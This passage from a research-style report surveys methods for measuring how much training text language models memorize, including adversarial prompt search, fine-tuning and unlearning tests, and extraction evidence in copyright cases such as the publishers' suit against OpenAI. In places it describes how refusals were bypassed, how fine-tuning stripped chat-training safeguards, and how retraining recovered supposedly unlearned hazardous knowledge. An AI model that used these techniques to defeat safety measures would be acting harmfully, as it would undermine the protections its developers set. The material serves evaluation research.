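Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably find nothing, while the best of 100,000 prompts would work one time in ten.

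A test of the forecasting method used Claude models, with up to 100,000 automatically written prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten.

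These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Randomly altered requests roughly satisfy this assumption because the same rule generates every version, but an attacker who studies the refusals and changes tactics violates it. The line also depends on only ten scores, so an unusual test set can shift it considerably. Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, but a large service may receive billions of queries. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful answer.

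### When the search supplies the text

More attempts can also produce false evidence of memorization if a program uses them to search for a prompt that yields one particular text. With enough freedom, the search may in effect encode the text in the prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, try to prevent this by comparing lengths. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

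ACR = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

Under one definition, a model has memorized a text if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly under greedy decoding, so that the ratio of text length to prompt length is above 1. The rationale is that the model must have stored the text in its weights if a shorter prompt can produce it.

Simple safeguards don't defeat this test. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama 2 7B Chat not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but the search still found a short prompt that made it output the quotation. They also checked for false positives with Pythia models. On Pythia 1.4B, almost half of a set of famous quotations passed the test, but no random strings or sentences from news articles published after the model's training did. They concluded that the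 method was robust against false positives.

Cooper and colleagues later found one, the remark mentioned earlier, which the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, after Llama 2 13B was trained. They first tested the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token text, a ratio of 1.21. For Brunson's 23-token remark, it found a 22-token prompt, a ratio of 1.05, so the remark also passed the test.

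This is a single case, and Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule than an exact greedy match. They required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token, because the original software often reported successes that failed when the model generated the text. At that minimum, Brunson's remark would appear in about 9% of samples. The prompt also contained several words from the remark, which the method allows. A penalty for shared words, or a threshold somewhat above 1, might exclude this case.

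But the reasoning behind the test has a deeper weakness, because token count is a poor measure of information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits, and 22 of them can carry about 330. Ordinary English is much more predictable. If the model gives each token of a 23-token sentence a probability of 10%, specifying the whole sentence takes only about 76 bits. A prompt can therefore be shorter than the text and still contain all the information needed to produce it.

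Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, include a penalty for shared wording in their search. One language model drafts a request based on the target passage, and another rewrites it repeatedly. At each step the software keeps the version with the highest score:

score = α × overlap(output, target) − (1 − α) × overlap(prompt, target)

The weight α sets how heavily the penalty counts. In models trained to follow instructions, the resulting prompts produced answers with 23.7% more overlap with the training text than the original prefixes did. The penalty reduces copying from the prompt, but a request that paraphrases the passage can still convey its content. The overlap measure also counts words that appear in the same order with gaps between them, so an answer on the same subject will overlap somewhat without any memorization. The result is good evidence that original prefixes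 are not always the most effective prompts, but it does not mean that 23.7% more passages were extracted word for word.

The book extractions by Ahmed and colleagues are much less open to this objection. Their software also selected among many prompts, but the prompts contained only a sentence or two of the book, too little text to encode the 6,658 consecutive near-verbatim words that followed.

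## Fine-tuning as a way of eliciting content

An adversarial prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any memorized text it elicits was already in the model, unless the prompt supplied it. Fine-tuning changes the weights before the test begins by continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples that the tester picks, so text extracted afterward may not have been in the original model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune their commercial models.

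Further training can raise a measured extraction rate by removing refusals, by restoring access to content that the model stores but rarely produces, or by teaching the model the content. Only the first two reveal what the model stored before the further training, though the measured rate may be the same in all three cases.

### Revealing and teaching

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly, and its score rises to 80% after a tester fine-tunes it on 500 other questions with their answers. The model may already have contained the missing facts but refused to answer or seldom produced them. Or the 500 answers may have supplied those facts, or enough information to work them out. The tester can check by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that lacks the facts. If that model also reaches 80%, the training taught the answers. If it stays near 30%, the first model probably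 already contained them.

Whether fine-tuning teaches a model new content or draws out content it already held can matter less for safety than for copyright, since a malicious user with the weights can do either just as easily. But anyone who teaches a model hazardous facts must already have them, so the model adds less to the danger in that case.

Cooper describes how the researcher Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to undo its chat training. Rando then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. The result is informative about ChatGPT only if the articles came from its earlier training and not from the fine-tuning examples.

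Removing refusals can also damage a model, and a model that complies with every request but answers incorrectly reveals very little. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive fine-tuning and similar attacks, therefore measures general ability as well as compliance with harmful requests.

### Plot summaries instead of prefixes

The largest experiment of this kind on books is by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who deleted passages from training data.) They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Their procedure was as follows:

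1. They cut each book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the characters' names and the order of events.
2. They fine-tuned each model to expand such summaries into full text in the author's style, using books other than the one under test.
3. They gave the fine-tuned model the summaries of the test book and drew 100 samples for each.
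4. They marked every run of five or more consecutive words that appeared both in an output and anywhere in the book. To avoid counting text from the prompt, they removed any five-word run that was also in the summary.

Their measure, which they call bmc@5, is

coverage = words of the book inside at least one remaining match / all words in the book

This measure is much looser than the coverage measure in the earlier whole-book experiments, which required the model to give a 50-token suffix a high enough probability. It also pools a lot of output, since a book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 samples, together about 100 times as long as the book.

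Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had average coverage of 7.36%, and none of its word-for-word matches was longer than 26 words. For 30 of the books, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same author's other works, and average coverage across the three models was 35.2%. For the other 51, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and the average was 48.5%. The highest figures were around 85–90%. The higher average for the second group doesn't show that Murakami's novels work better for fine-tuning, because that group includes many huge bestsellers, such as *Twilight*.

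These are some of the results for GPT-4o. The model for *Atonement* trained on Ian McEwan's other books, and the model for the rest trained on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match in one output | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
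| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Atonement* | 4.9% | 31.1% | 149 words | 29 |

Coverage and long matches can rank books in opposite orders. GPT-4o never reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of *The Client*, yet that book has much higher coverage than *Atonement*.

### Did the fine-tuning teach the text?

Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels cannot have taught the model the long matches, because none of those novels contains 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with five random pairs of training and test authors, and coverage was almost the same as after training on Murakami (a correlation of 0.98).

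They then tried two other kinds of training data, testing both on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with the models' original training data, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. On this view, training on text the model has already seen reactivates its memory of other books.

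This explanation is plausible, but a test on one book is weak evidence for it. Synthetic stories also differ from literary novels in style, and Cooper suggests that training on real literary prose might simply make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the wording of a novel. After training on synthetic stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Gemini reached 28.2% with a longest match of 64 words, and DeepSeek reached 20.3% with one of 90 words. Matches of 64 and 90 words are good evidence of memorization, so overlapping training data may help extraction without being necessary for it.

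The most convincing control uses Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the weights of both the base model and the chat-trained version. The base model reached coverage of up to 92.0%, with matches of up to 2,680 words, while the chat-trained version reached only 10.5% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chat-trained version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The same pattern appeared for two French novels, even though the fine-tuning data was entirely in English. The base model could already produce long passages from these books, so fine-tuning mostly restored an ability that chat training had suppressed. Outsiders can't run this comparison on GPT-4o or Gemini, because their base models are not public.

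### The dispute over five-word matches

Cooper and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of overstated extraction, and Cooper criticizes it at length in a separate paper. The main objections are that five words are too few and that the summaries may supply the words the models appear to have memorized.

Liu and colleagues break down coverage by the length of the longest match that contains each covered word:

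| Length of match | Trained on Murakami | Trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Cooper objected that the paper did not report the lengths of the matches, so this table may come from a different version. The table largely supports the objection to short matches, since most of the covered words are in matches far shorter than the usual minimum of about 37 words. Multiplying the average coverage of 48.5% by 5.6% suggests that about 2.7% of a typical book in the Murakami group is in matches of at least 50 words. Including every match of 20 words or more raises this to about 5.7%. The share that meets the usual minimum is between these figures, far below 48.5%.

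The models reproduced a few books at much greater length than the average. Matches of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's outputs, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. For these books, the claim that the models memorized a large part of the text holds under a much stricter rule. At the other extreme, Cooper counts 24 of the 243 book-model combinations in which coverage is 20% to 51% but no single output has a match longer than 20 words with the excerpt it was meant to expand.

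Cooper uses an invented piece of *Lord of the Rings* fan fiction to show how words from the prompt can leak into the output. The summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches the book exactly. This counts as an eight-word match even though the summary supplied the names and the event. Removing five-word runs that appear in the summary doesn't remove this match, because the summary is worded differently. Cooper also found that the published code instructs GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such matches more likely.

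Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries closer to the original led to more extraction. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of closeness had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match (all correlations were within 0.09 of zero). This is reassuring about the longest matches, but they did not measure how many shorter matches the summaries produced.

They also found that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described. This is better evidence against leaking, because a summary of one scene is very unlikely to supply 20 consecutive words of another. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction, so the disagreement is about how much of each book the models memorized.

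Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage chance alone produces. Pairs of unrelated books had 0.90% coverage of each other on average. When they compared a book with text that fine-tuned models had written from summaries of an unrelated book, the average was 11.10%. This is higher than the 7.36% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though GPT-4o had summaries of the same books it was scored against. Some of the increase after fine-tuning therefore probably comes from the models writing more like novelists.

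Subtracting 11.1% from the same-author average of 35.2% leaves about 24%. This probably still overestimates memorization, because the 11.1% comes from summaries of the wrong book, which could not leak the right characters and events. A better control would run the whole procedure on novels published after the models' training, with summaries of those novels. Most of the 35.2% would be memorization if these novels scored 12%, but hardly any of it would be if they scored 30%. Until someone runs this test, the long matches are a much safer basis for a claim than the coverage figures.

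The budget was also unusually large. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500.

### Retraining on facts that a model has unlearned

Fine-tuning is also a tougher test of unlearning than leak@k, which samples many answers. If fine-tuning on a few examples of the removed material quickly restores the rest, the unlearning method probably only hid it. But the examples may also teach the model what it is supposed to have forgotten.

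Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, try to prevent this by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others that nobody could infer from them. They start from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards, the method has removed the answer only if

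I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The left side is the mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had instead been founded in 1949, the weights after complete unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimate it with an attack:

1. They divide a set of independent facts into five groups of 157.
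2. They use an unlearning method to try to remove all five groups from the model.
3. They retrain the model on four groups (628 facts) and test it on the fifth with multiple-choice questions.

They give the original model the same retraining and compare the two:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability while also training it on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts included the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. For facts Llama had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for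 every method, as long as the method did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material meant to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the removed knowledge about the years of events.

To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years. They trained a model that had never seen these facts on four groups of them and tested it on the fifth. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training on the four groups therefore taught it very little about the birth years in the fifth.

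They also checked that retraining can find knowledge that a model is hiding. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the birthdays they were trying to remove fell to 35%, and retraining on some of those birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

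The control is weaker for real facts. Llama learned about 20th-century events in its original training, and Deeb and Roger had no version trained without them, so they relied on choosing facts that do not help predict one another. For the hazardous-knowledge questions, they filtered an existing benchmark because some of its questions drew on the same information.

### When retraining recovers little

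On the made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, the control result alone would give a model that had never seen the birthdays a recovery rate of about 31%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed nearly all the information.

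Deeb and Roger suspect that facts a model learns during a short period of fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to erase than facts it learns in its original training. If so, tests that first teach a model invented facts, such as TOFU, which uses facts about imaginary authors, could make unlearning methods look more effective than they would be on real hazardous knowledge.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some would not recover the others. The retraining may also be too weak. After an extensive search for effective training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, as from the original model.

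*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examines six unlearning methods and concludes that they tend to be either reversible or too destructive. Emphasizing keywords in the prompt can recover the supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining. Since this leaves the weights unchanged, it can't teach the model anything lasting, but the keywords might give away the answer, so the test needs a control that uses the same prompt on a model that never had the knowledge. A method that is too destructive makes the model forget much more than intended, so a low score on the removed material may only reflect general damage.

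*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues for testing models by changing their weights or internal activations as well as by prompting them. It compares both kinds of attack on models with unlearning or safety training, and finds that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. This would be useful to a developer who can't try every jailbreak. But the correlation doesn't show whether a particular fine-tuning run revealed knowledge or taught it, so that run still needs its own control.

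### Models that never had the knowledge

The best control for real knowledge would be a data-filtered model, which developers train from scratch after deleting the material in question. A tester could then give the original, unlearned and filtered models the same retraining and calculate

share revealed = (A_unlearned − A_filtered) / (A_original − A_filtered)

where each A is a model's accuracy after retraining. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 72%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 90%. If the filtered model scores 30%, the share revealed is 42/50, or 84%, so unlearning hid most of the knowledge without removing it. If the filtered model scores 64%, the share is only 8/16, or 50%. Most of the unlearned model's score would then be available to any model with the same retraining, whether or not it had ever seen the deleted material.

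The formula assumes that the models are otherwise alike and that retraining works equally well on all of them. When the original and filtered models have similar scores, a small measurement error has a large effect on the ratio.

Deeb and Roger consider filtering an impractical way to remove dangerous knowledge because training a large model from scratch takes so much computation. The same obstacle applies to using a filtered model as a control. A control is much easier to make with invented facts, since a tester can leave some of them out of the training data. The TOFU model that was never trained on the 20 authors is one example.

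The filter also has to catch paraphrases and near-copies, which were the main reason models could still complete deleted passages in the earlier experiment. If the filtered model was trained on the material in another form, it will score too high after retraining, and the tester will mistake some of the knowledge that retraining revealed for knowledge that it taught.

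## Extraction rates in copyright disputes

In the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, each side's experts chose their own procedures for measuring extraction, so their rates seem to contradict each other. The plaintiffs are The New York Times, eight regional newspapers including the *Chicago Tribune*, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. They claim copyright in more than 10.8 million works, mostly articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

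In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The main question is whether training on the articles was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI relies on low extraction rates for three of them. It argues that its models generate new text, that users see almost none of what it copied, and that short excerpts that rarely appear can't replace the article.

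### The rates in OpenAI's brief

These are the main results that OpenAI reports, including those of the publishers' experts:

| Test | What the percentage or count refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched ChatGPT logs | Conversations | 24 in 20 million (0.00012%) |
| OpenAI's expert prompted models about 710 random articles | Outputs | 0 in over 68,000 |
| OpenAI's expert used over 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles | Text of each article | 2.3% on average |
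| The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts | Articles partly extracted | Fewer than 2.6% |
| The same tests by the publishers' experts | Text of each partly extracted article | Under 4.4% on average |

The last two rows come from the same tests, so multiplying them gives the average share of text extracted across all the articles, including those that yielded nothing:

2.6% × 4.4% ≈ 0.11%

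This figure should be compared with the 2.3%, because both are averages over every article in their respective tests. By this measure, OpenAI's expert extracted at least 20 times as much text per article as the publishers' experts did, even though 2.3% is smaller than 4.4%.

The number of attempts may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's expert used about 500 prompts per article. If the publishers' experts spread their 250 million prompts over all the articles at issue, they used about 23 per article. An average over 19 articles is also sensitive to outliers, because a single article with 44% of its text extracted would produce 2.3% even if the other 18 yielded nothing. The 19 articles came from 19 different outlets, so The Times, which owns over half the works in the case, had little weight in the average.

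The 2.6% is a share of all the works that the publishers in question assert, which may include works the model never trained on. A test is unlikely to extract those. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says the publishers' own experts claim that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works were used in training. If the same proportion holds for the publishers whose experts ran these tests, the upper limit among articles used in training is about 4.5%.

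The 710-article test generated about 96 outputs per article, and none contained regurgitated text. If up to 2.6% of articles can be partly extracted, a random sample of 710 would include up to about 18 such articles. Finding no regurgitation is therefore compatible with the publishers' results.

OpenAI also compares the 4.4% with the Google Books case, in which an appeals court approved Google's scanning of whole books in 2015. The plaintiffs' experts in that case extracted 16% of a book. The comparison favors OpenAI, and would favor it more if it used word counts, since 4.4% of an 800-word article is about 35 words, while 16% of an 80,000-word book is 12,800. But an average of 4.4% could also arise if one article in 25 were extracted whole and the rest yielded almost nothing. A publisher suing over that article would care much more about its full extraction than about the average. The comparison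 with Google fails completely for some books, such as *Harry Potter*, which Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost in full from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Reading the log rates

The rate of 0.00012% of conversations can't be converted into a share of articles that users could extract, but it can be scaled up to a number of incidents. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the number of people using its models at over a billion a week. If each had one conversation a week, even this tiny share would mean about 1,200 instances of regurgitation a week from these publishers' articles.

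Random error matters little here. For a random sample with 24 instances, the 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 36, which would put the true rate between 0.00008% and 0.00018%.

OpenAI's brief also gives rates from the publishers' experts: 0.00011% for The Times and the regional papers, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. Each rate covers only one group's articles, though OpenAI presents them as a range. Their sum, 0.00014%, estimates how often ChatGPT regurgitates any of the publishers' work, and is slightly above the rate that OpenAI's expert found.

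The sum is approximate because the experts did not all search the same number of conversations. Even a single match in 20 million conversations would be a rate of 0.000005%, so The Intercept's lower rate must come from a set of at least 40 million.

These rates also depend on how long a match must be to count. The longest passages that OpenAI cites from the logs are 29 and 43 words long. The 29-word passage is shorter than the usual minimum of about 37 words, so it would not count as extraction in most of the experiments on books. The log searches accepted shorter matches than those experiments did, but they may have missed near-verbatim copies, since OpenAI describes the 24 matches as verbatim.

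### The dispute over the log sample

A small random error is no help if the sample itself is biased. In July 2026 the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs in their filings, asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They had originally requested 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. (OpenAI says that The Times at one point demanded 1.4 billion.)

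Their main complaint is that many logs no longer exist or can't be searched. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations into an unsearchable form and destroyed billions more that users had deleted or chosen not to save. They say it also destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, which programmers use to access its models, and that the deletions continued after May 2025, when the court ordered OpenAI to preserve such data.

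The missing API logs make the rates harder to compare, because the publishers' experts used model settings available only through the API. The 2.6% therefore partly reflects a kind of access that the consumer logs don't cover. Nobody can use the 20 million conversations to estimate how often API customers received copied articles.

OpenAI also replaced some of the conversations originally selected for the sample, over a million because it had deleted them and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put each group at 5% of the sample, or 10% in total, but 731,402 is only 3.7% of 20 million, so the total is closer to 9%.

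Replacing 9% of the sample probably didn't change the rate much. The original sample would have had ten times the reported rate only if the 1.8 million missing conversations contained about 220 instances, or roughly one in 8,000, compared with about one in 830,000 in the rest of the sample. People who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely to delete the conversation afterward, but a hundredfold difference would be surprising. The billions of logs that were never available for sampling are a much bigger gap, because the sample can't show how many instances they contained.

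Redactions could also have hidden some copying. The sample OpenAI first handed over, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides names and their own web domains. In a verbatim search, removing a senator's name from the middle of a copied paragraph would split one long match into two shorter ones, and both may fall below the required length. OpenAI's expert searched the logs "produced in this case", which suggests that he used a redacted version. A matching rule that allowed a few missing words would have reduced the problem.

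### Logs from before the filter

The publishers also wanted logs from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million such logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had assembled most of these logs by June 2023 for an internal project called Giraffe, which developed tools to search for copied text. They also say that OpenAI told the court for two years that it had no practical way to run such searches.

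During the earlier dispute about handing over the sample, OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that it had offered weeks before to find potentially relevant logs by n-gram matching, a search for shared sequences of words. Searching every surviving log this way would avoid sampling error, but it would still miss deleted conversations and any copying that the matching rule excluded.

The older logs apparently have a lower rate of copying than the newer ones. According to PPC Land, the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, which matches the size of the sample plus the 88 million older logs. If those 68 include the 24 from the sample, the older logs contain 44, a rate of 0.00005%, which is less than half the rate in the sample. If the filter had been suppressing a lot of copying, one would expect the older logs to have the higher rate.

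One possible reason is web browsing. The News Plaintiffs say the sample includes conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages, while the older sets don't. ChatGPT can copy a sentence from a page it has just retrieved without having memorized it. Some of the 24 instances may have been copied this way, and if so, the 0.00012% overstates how often users receive memorized text. Differences between the experts' search methods could also explain the gap.

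The publishers want the court to exclude the sample, find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their articles, and tell the jury so. Such a finding would be a penalty for withholding evidence rather than a measurement. The publishers still want to use the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works, not as a representative set of conversations.

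### Examples without a denominator

Exhibit J to The Times's complaint lists successful extractions, in which ChatGPT copied the newspaper's articles. OpenAI says The Times manipulated the prompts to force these results. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

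The request is reasonable from a technical point of view. The examples show that extraction was possible, provided the prompts didn't contain the text that came out, but they can't show how easy it was unless The Times also discloses how many attempts failed. A hundred successes in 200 attempts would suggest that anyone with the same prompts could do it, while a hundred in ten million would support OpenAI's claim that ordinary users rarely see such outputs.

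### What the publishers argue instead

In their own motion for summary judgment, the publishers rely very little on extraction from OpenAI's models. They hold back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on sanctions, and ask for judgment on outputs only against Microsoft. They focus their arguments against OpenAI on the copies it made while collecting data and training models.

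For those claims they also need a matching rule, to show which articles were in the training data. According to PPC Land, The Times and the regional papers remove quotations, then count an article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis accepts an article if 95% of its words appear in the copy, and has a looser test for revised versions. These rules compare articles with a dataset, so a 16-word match here is no evidence about what the model can reproduce.

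In October the publishers filed their opposition to OpenAI's motion. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that OpenAI copied whole articles, that both training and web browsing serve the same purpose as the originals, and that the defendants must prove there was no market harm. If the court accepts this, a low extraction rate will not be enough to protect OpenAI, because the relevant copying happened before any user typed a prompt.

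OpenAI filed its own opposition the same day and again cited the 24 matches in 20 million conversations, as summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also accused the publishers of confusing training with browsing.

On November 11, 2026, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. Stein had not ruled on fair use by that date.

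### How other courts have treated extraction

In June 2025, two American judges decided related cases without evidence of extensive extraction. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued over the training of Llama. According to the expert evidence, Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with adversarial prompts. Judge Vince Chhabria considered this too little to matter and ruled for Meta.

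A limit of 50 words does not necessarily conflict with later measurements of Llama. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found 14.3% coverage of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, in Llama 3.1 70B. Their test looked for many separate passages of about 37 words and gave the model the preceding text each time, so someone could in principle extract a seventh of a book this way without ever getting more than 50 words at once. Maximum length is more useful for deciding whether one output could replace the book, and coverage is more useful for deciding how much of the book the model contains. Coverage of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was only 0.4%, so the choice of measure would hardly have affected his claim.

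In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books. Judge William Alsup could therefore assume that the model had memorized their work and still hold that training was fair use. Nobody asked him to decide whether Claude reproduces books, though the decision is sometimes cited as if it had found that Claude doesn't. OpenAI cites both rulings for the view that copying whole books for training was reasonable. The rulings are less helpful in a case where the plaintiffs present evidence of copied outputs.

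A regional court in Munich decided a case on such evidence in November 2025. GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and ChatGPT had returned them largely word for word. The court concluded that the lyrics were in the model's weights. It held that OpenAI had copied them both by storing them there and by showing them to users.

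Nine songs are far too few to estimate an extraction rate, but GEMA didn't need one because its claim was only about those songs. One clear success per song is strong evidence of memorization, since a request that contains only a song's title can't supply the lyrics. The songs were famous and many websites repeat their lyrics, so the result doesn't suggest that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of an obscure song.

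A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, it held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the images the model generated, so the court didn't rule on whether those infringed.

The Munich and London courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, but they also disagreed on the factual question of whether a model's weights can contain a work. Experiments on text models suggest that the answer depends on the work. Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of one Harry Potter novel and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, though Meta trained it on both. Asking whether a model stores its training data in general is therefore likely to mislead a court, which can get a useful answer by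 asking about a particular work instead.

### When a model counts as a copy

Legal scholars disagree about which measurement should decide such cases. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), submitted to Judge Stein, argues that whether a use is transformative depends on outputs under realistic conditions. On this view, the log rate is the right kind of evidence, and 250 million prompts from hired experts count for very little. This approach measures what readers actually receive, but it makes the court depend on logs that the defendant controls, so the deletions and redactions matter much more than they would if the publishers could rely on their own tests.

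Which conditions are realistic also depends on how people access the model. Few ChatGPT users would paste in half an article and ask for the rest, but a programmer with an open-weight model could do this thousands of times at little cost, with no filter to stop them. The same weights could therefore pass the test inside a chatbot but fail it after public release.

In American law, a copy includes any material object from which people can reproduce a work, even if they need a machine to do it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue from this definition that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it, regardless of how someone has to prompt the model to extract it. If they are right, neither the log rate nor the number of prompts affects whether the copy exists, though both could still affect fair use. The most relevant measurement would compare the work's generation probabilities with those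 of unseen text.

This position is most convincing for works like the first Harry Potter novel and less so for passages with very low probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, but sampling can reliably extract only a small part of it. Saying that people can reproduce the rest from the model seems strained if nobody has a practical method. Cooper and Grimmelmann could reply that the text was in the weights all along and that a better method may appear, as has happened repeatedly in this field.

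Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply a different test, treating a model as a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. This fits the Munich decision, where a simple request was enough. The test would also cover the *Harry Potter* experiment, in which Llama produced the whole book from part of its first line, if a court considers using a specialized search program straightforward.

The difficult cases fall between these and the publishers' tests. The publishers' experts used at least 890 prompts per article from which they extracted anything, assuming the 2.6% applies to no more than 10.8 million articles. Most of those prompts went to articles that yielded nothing, so extraction could still be straightforward for a reader who knew which articles the model had memorized and might need only a few attempts. A court applying this test would need to know the number of attempts for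 each article separately, how much of the article the prompts contained, and whether the expert used the public product.

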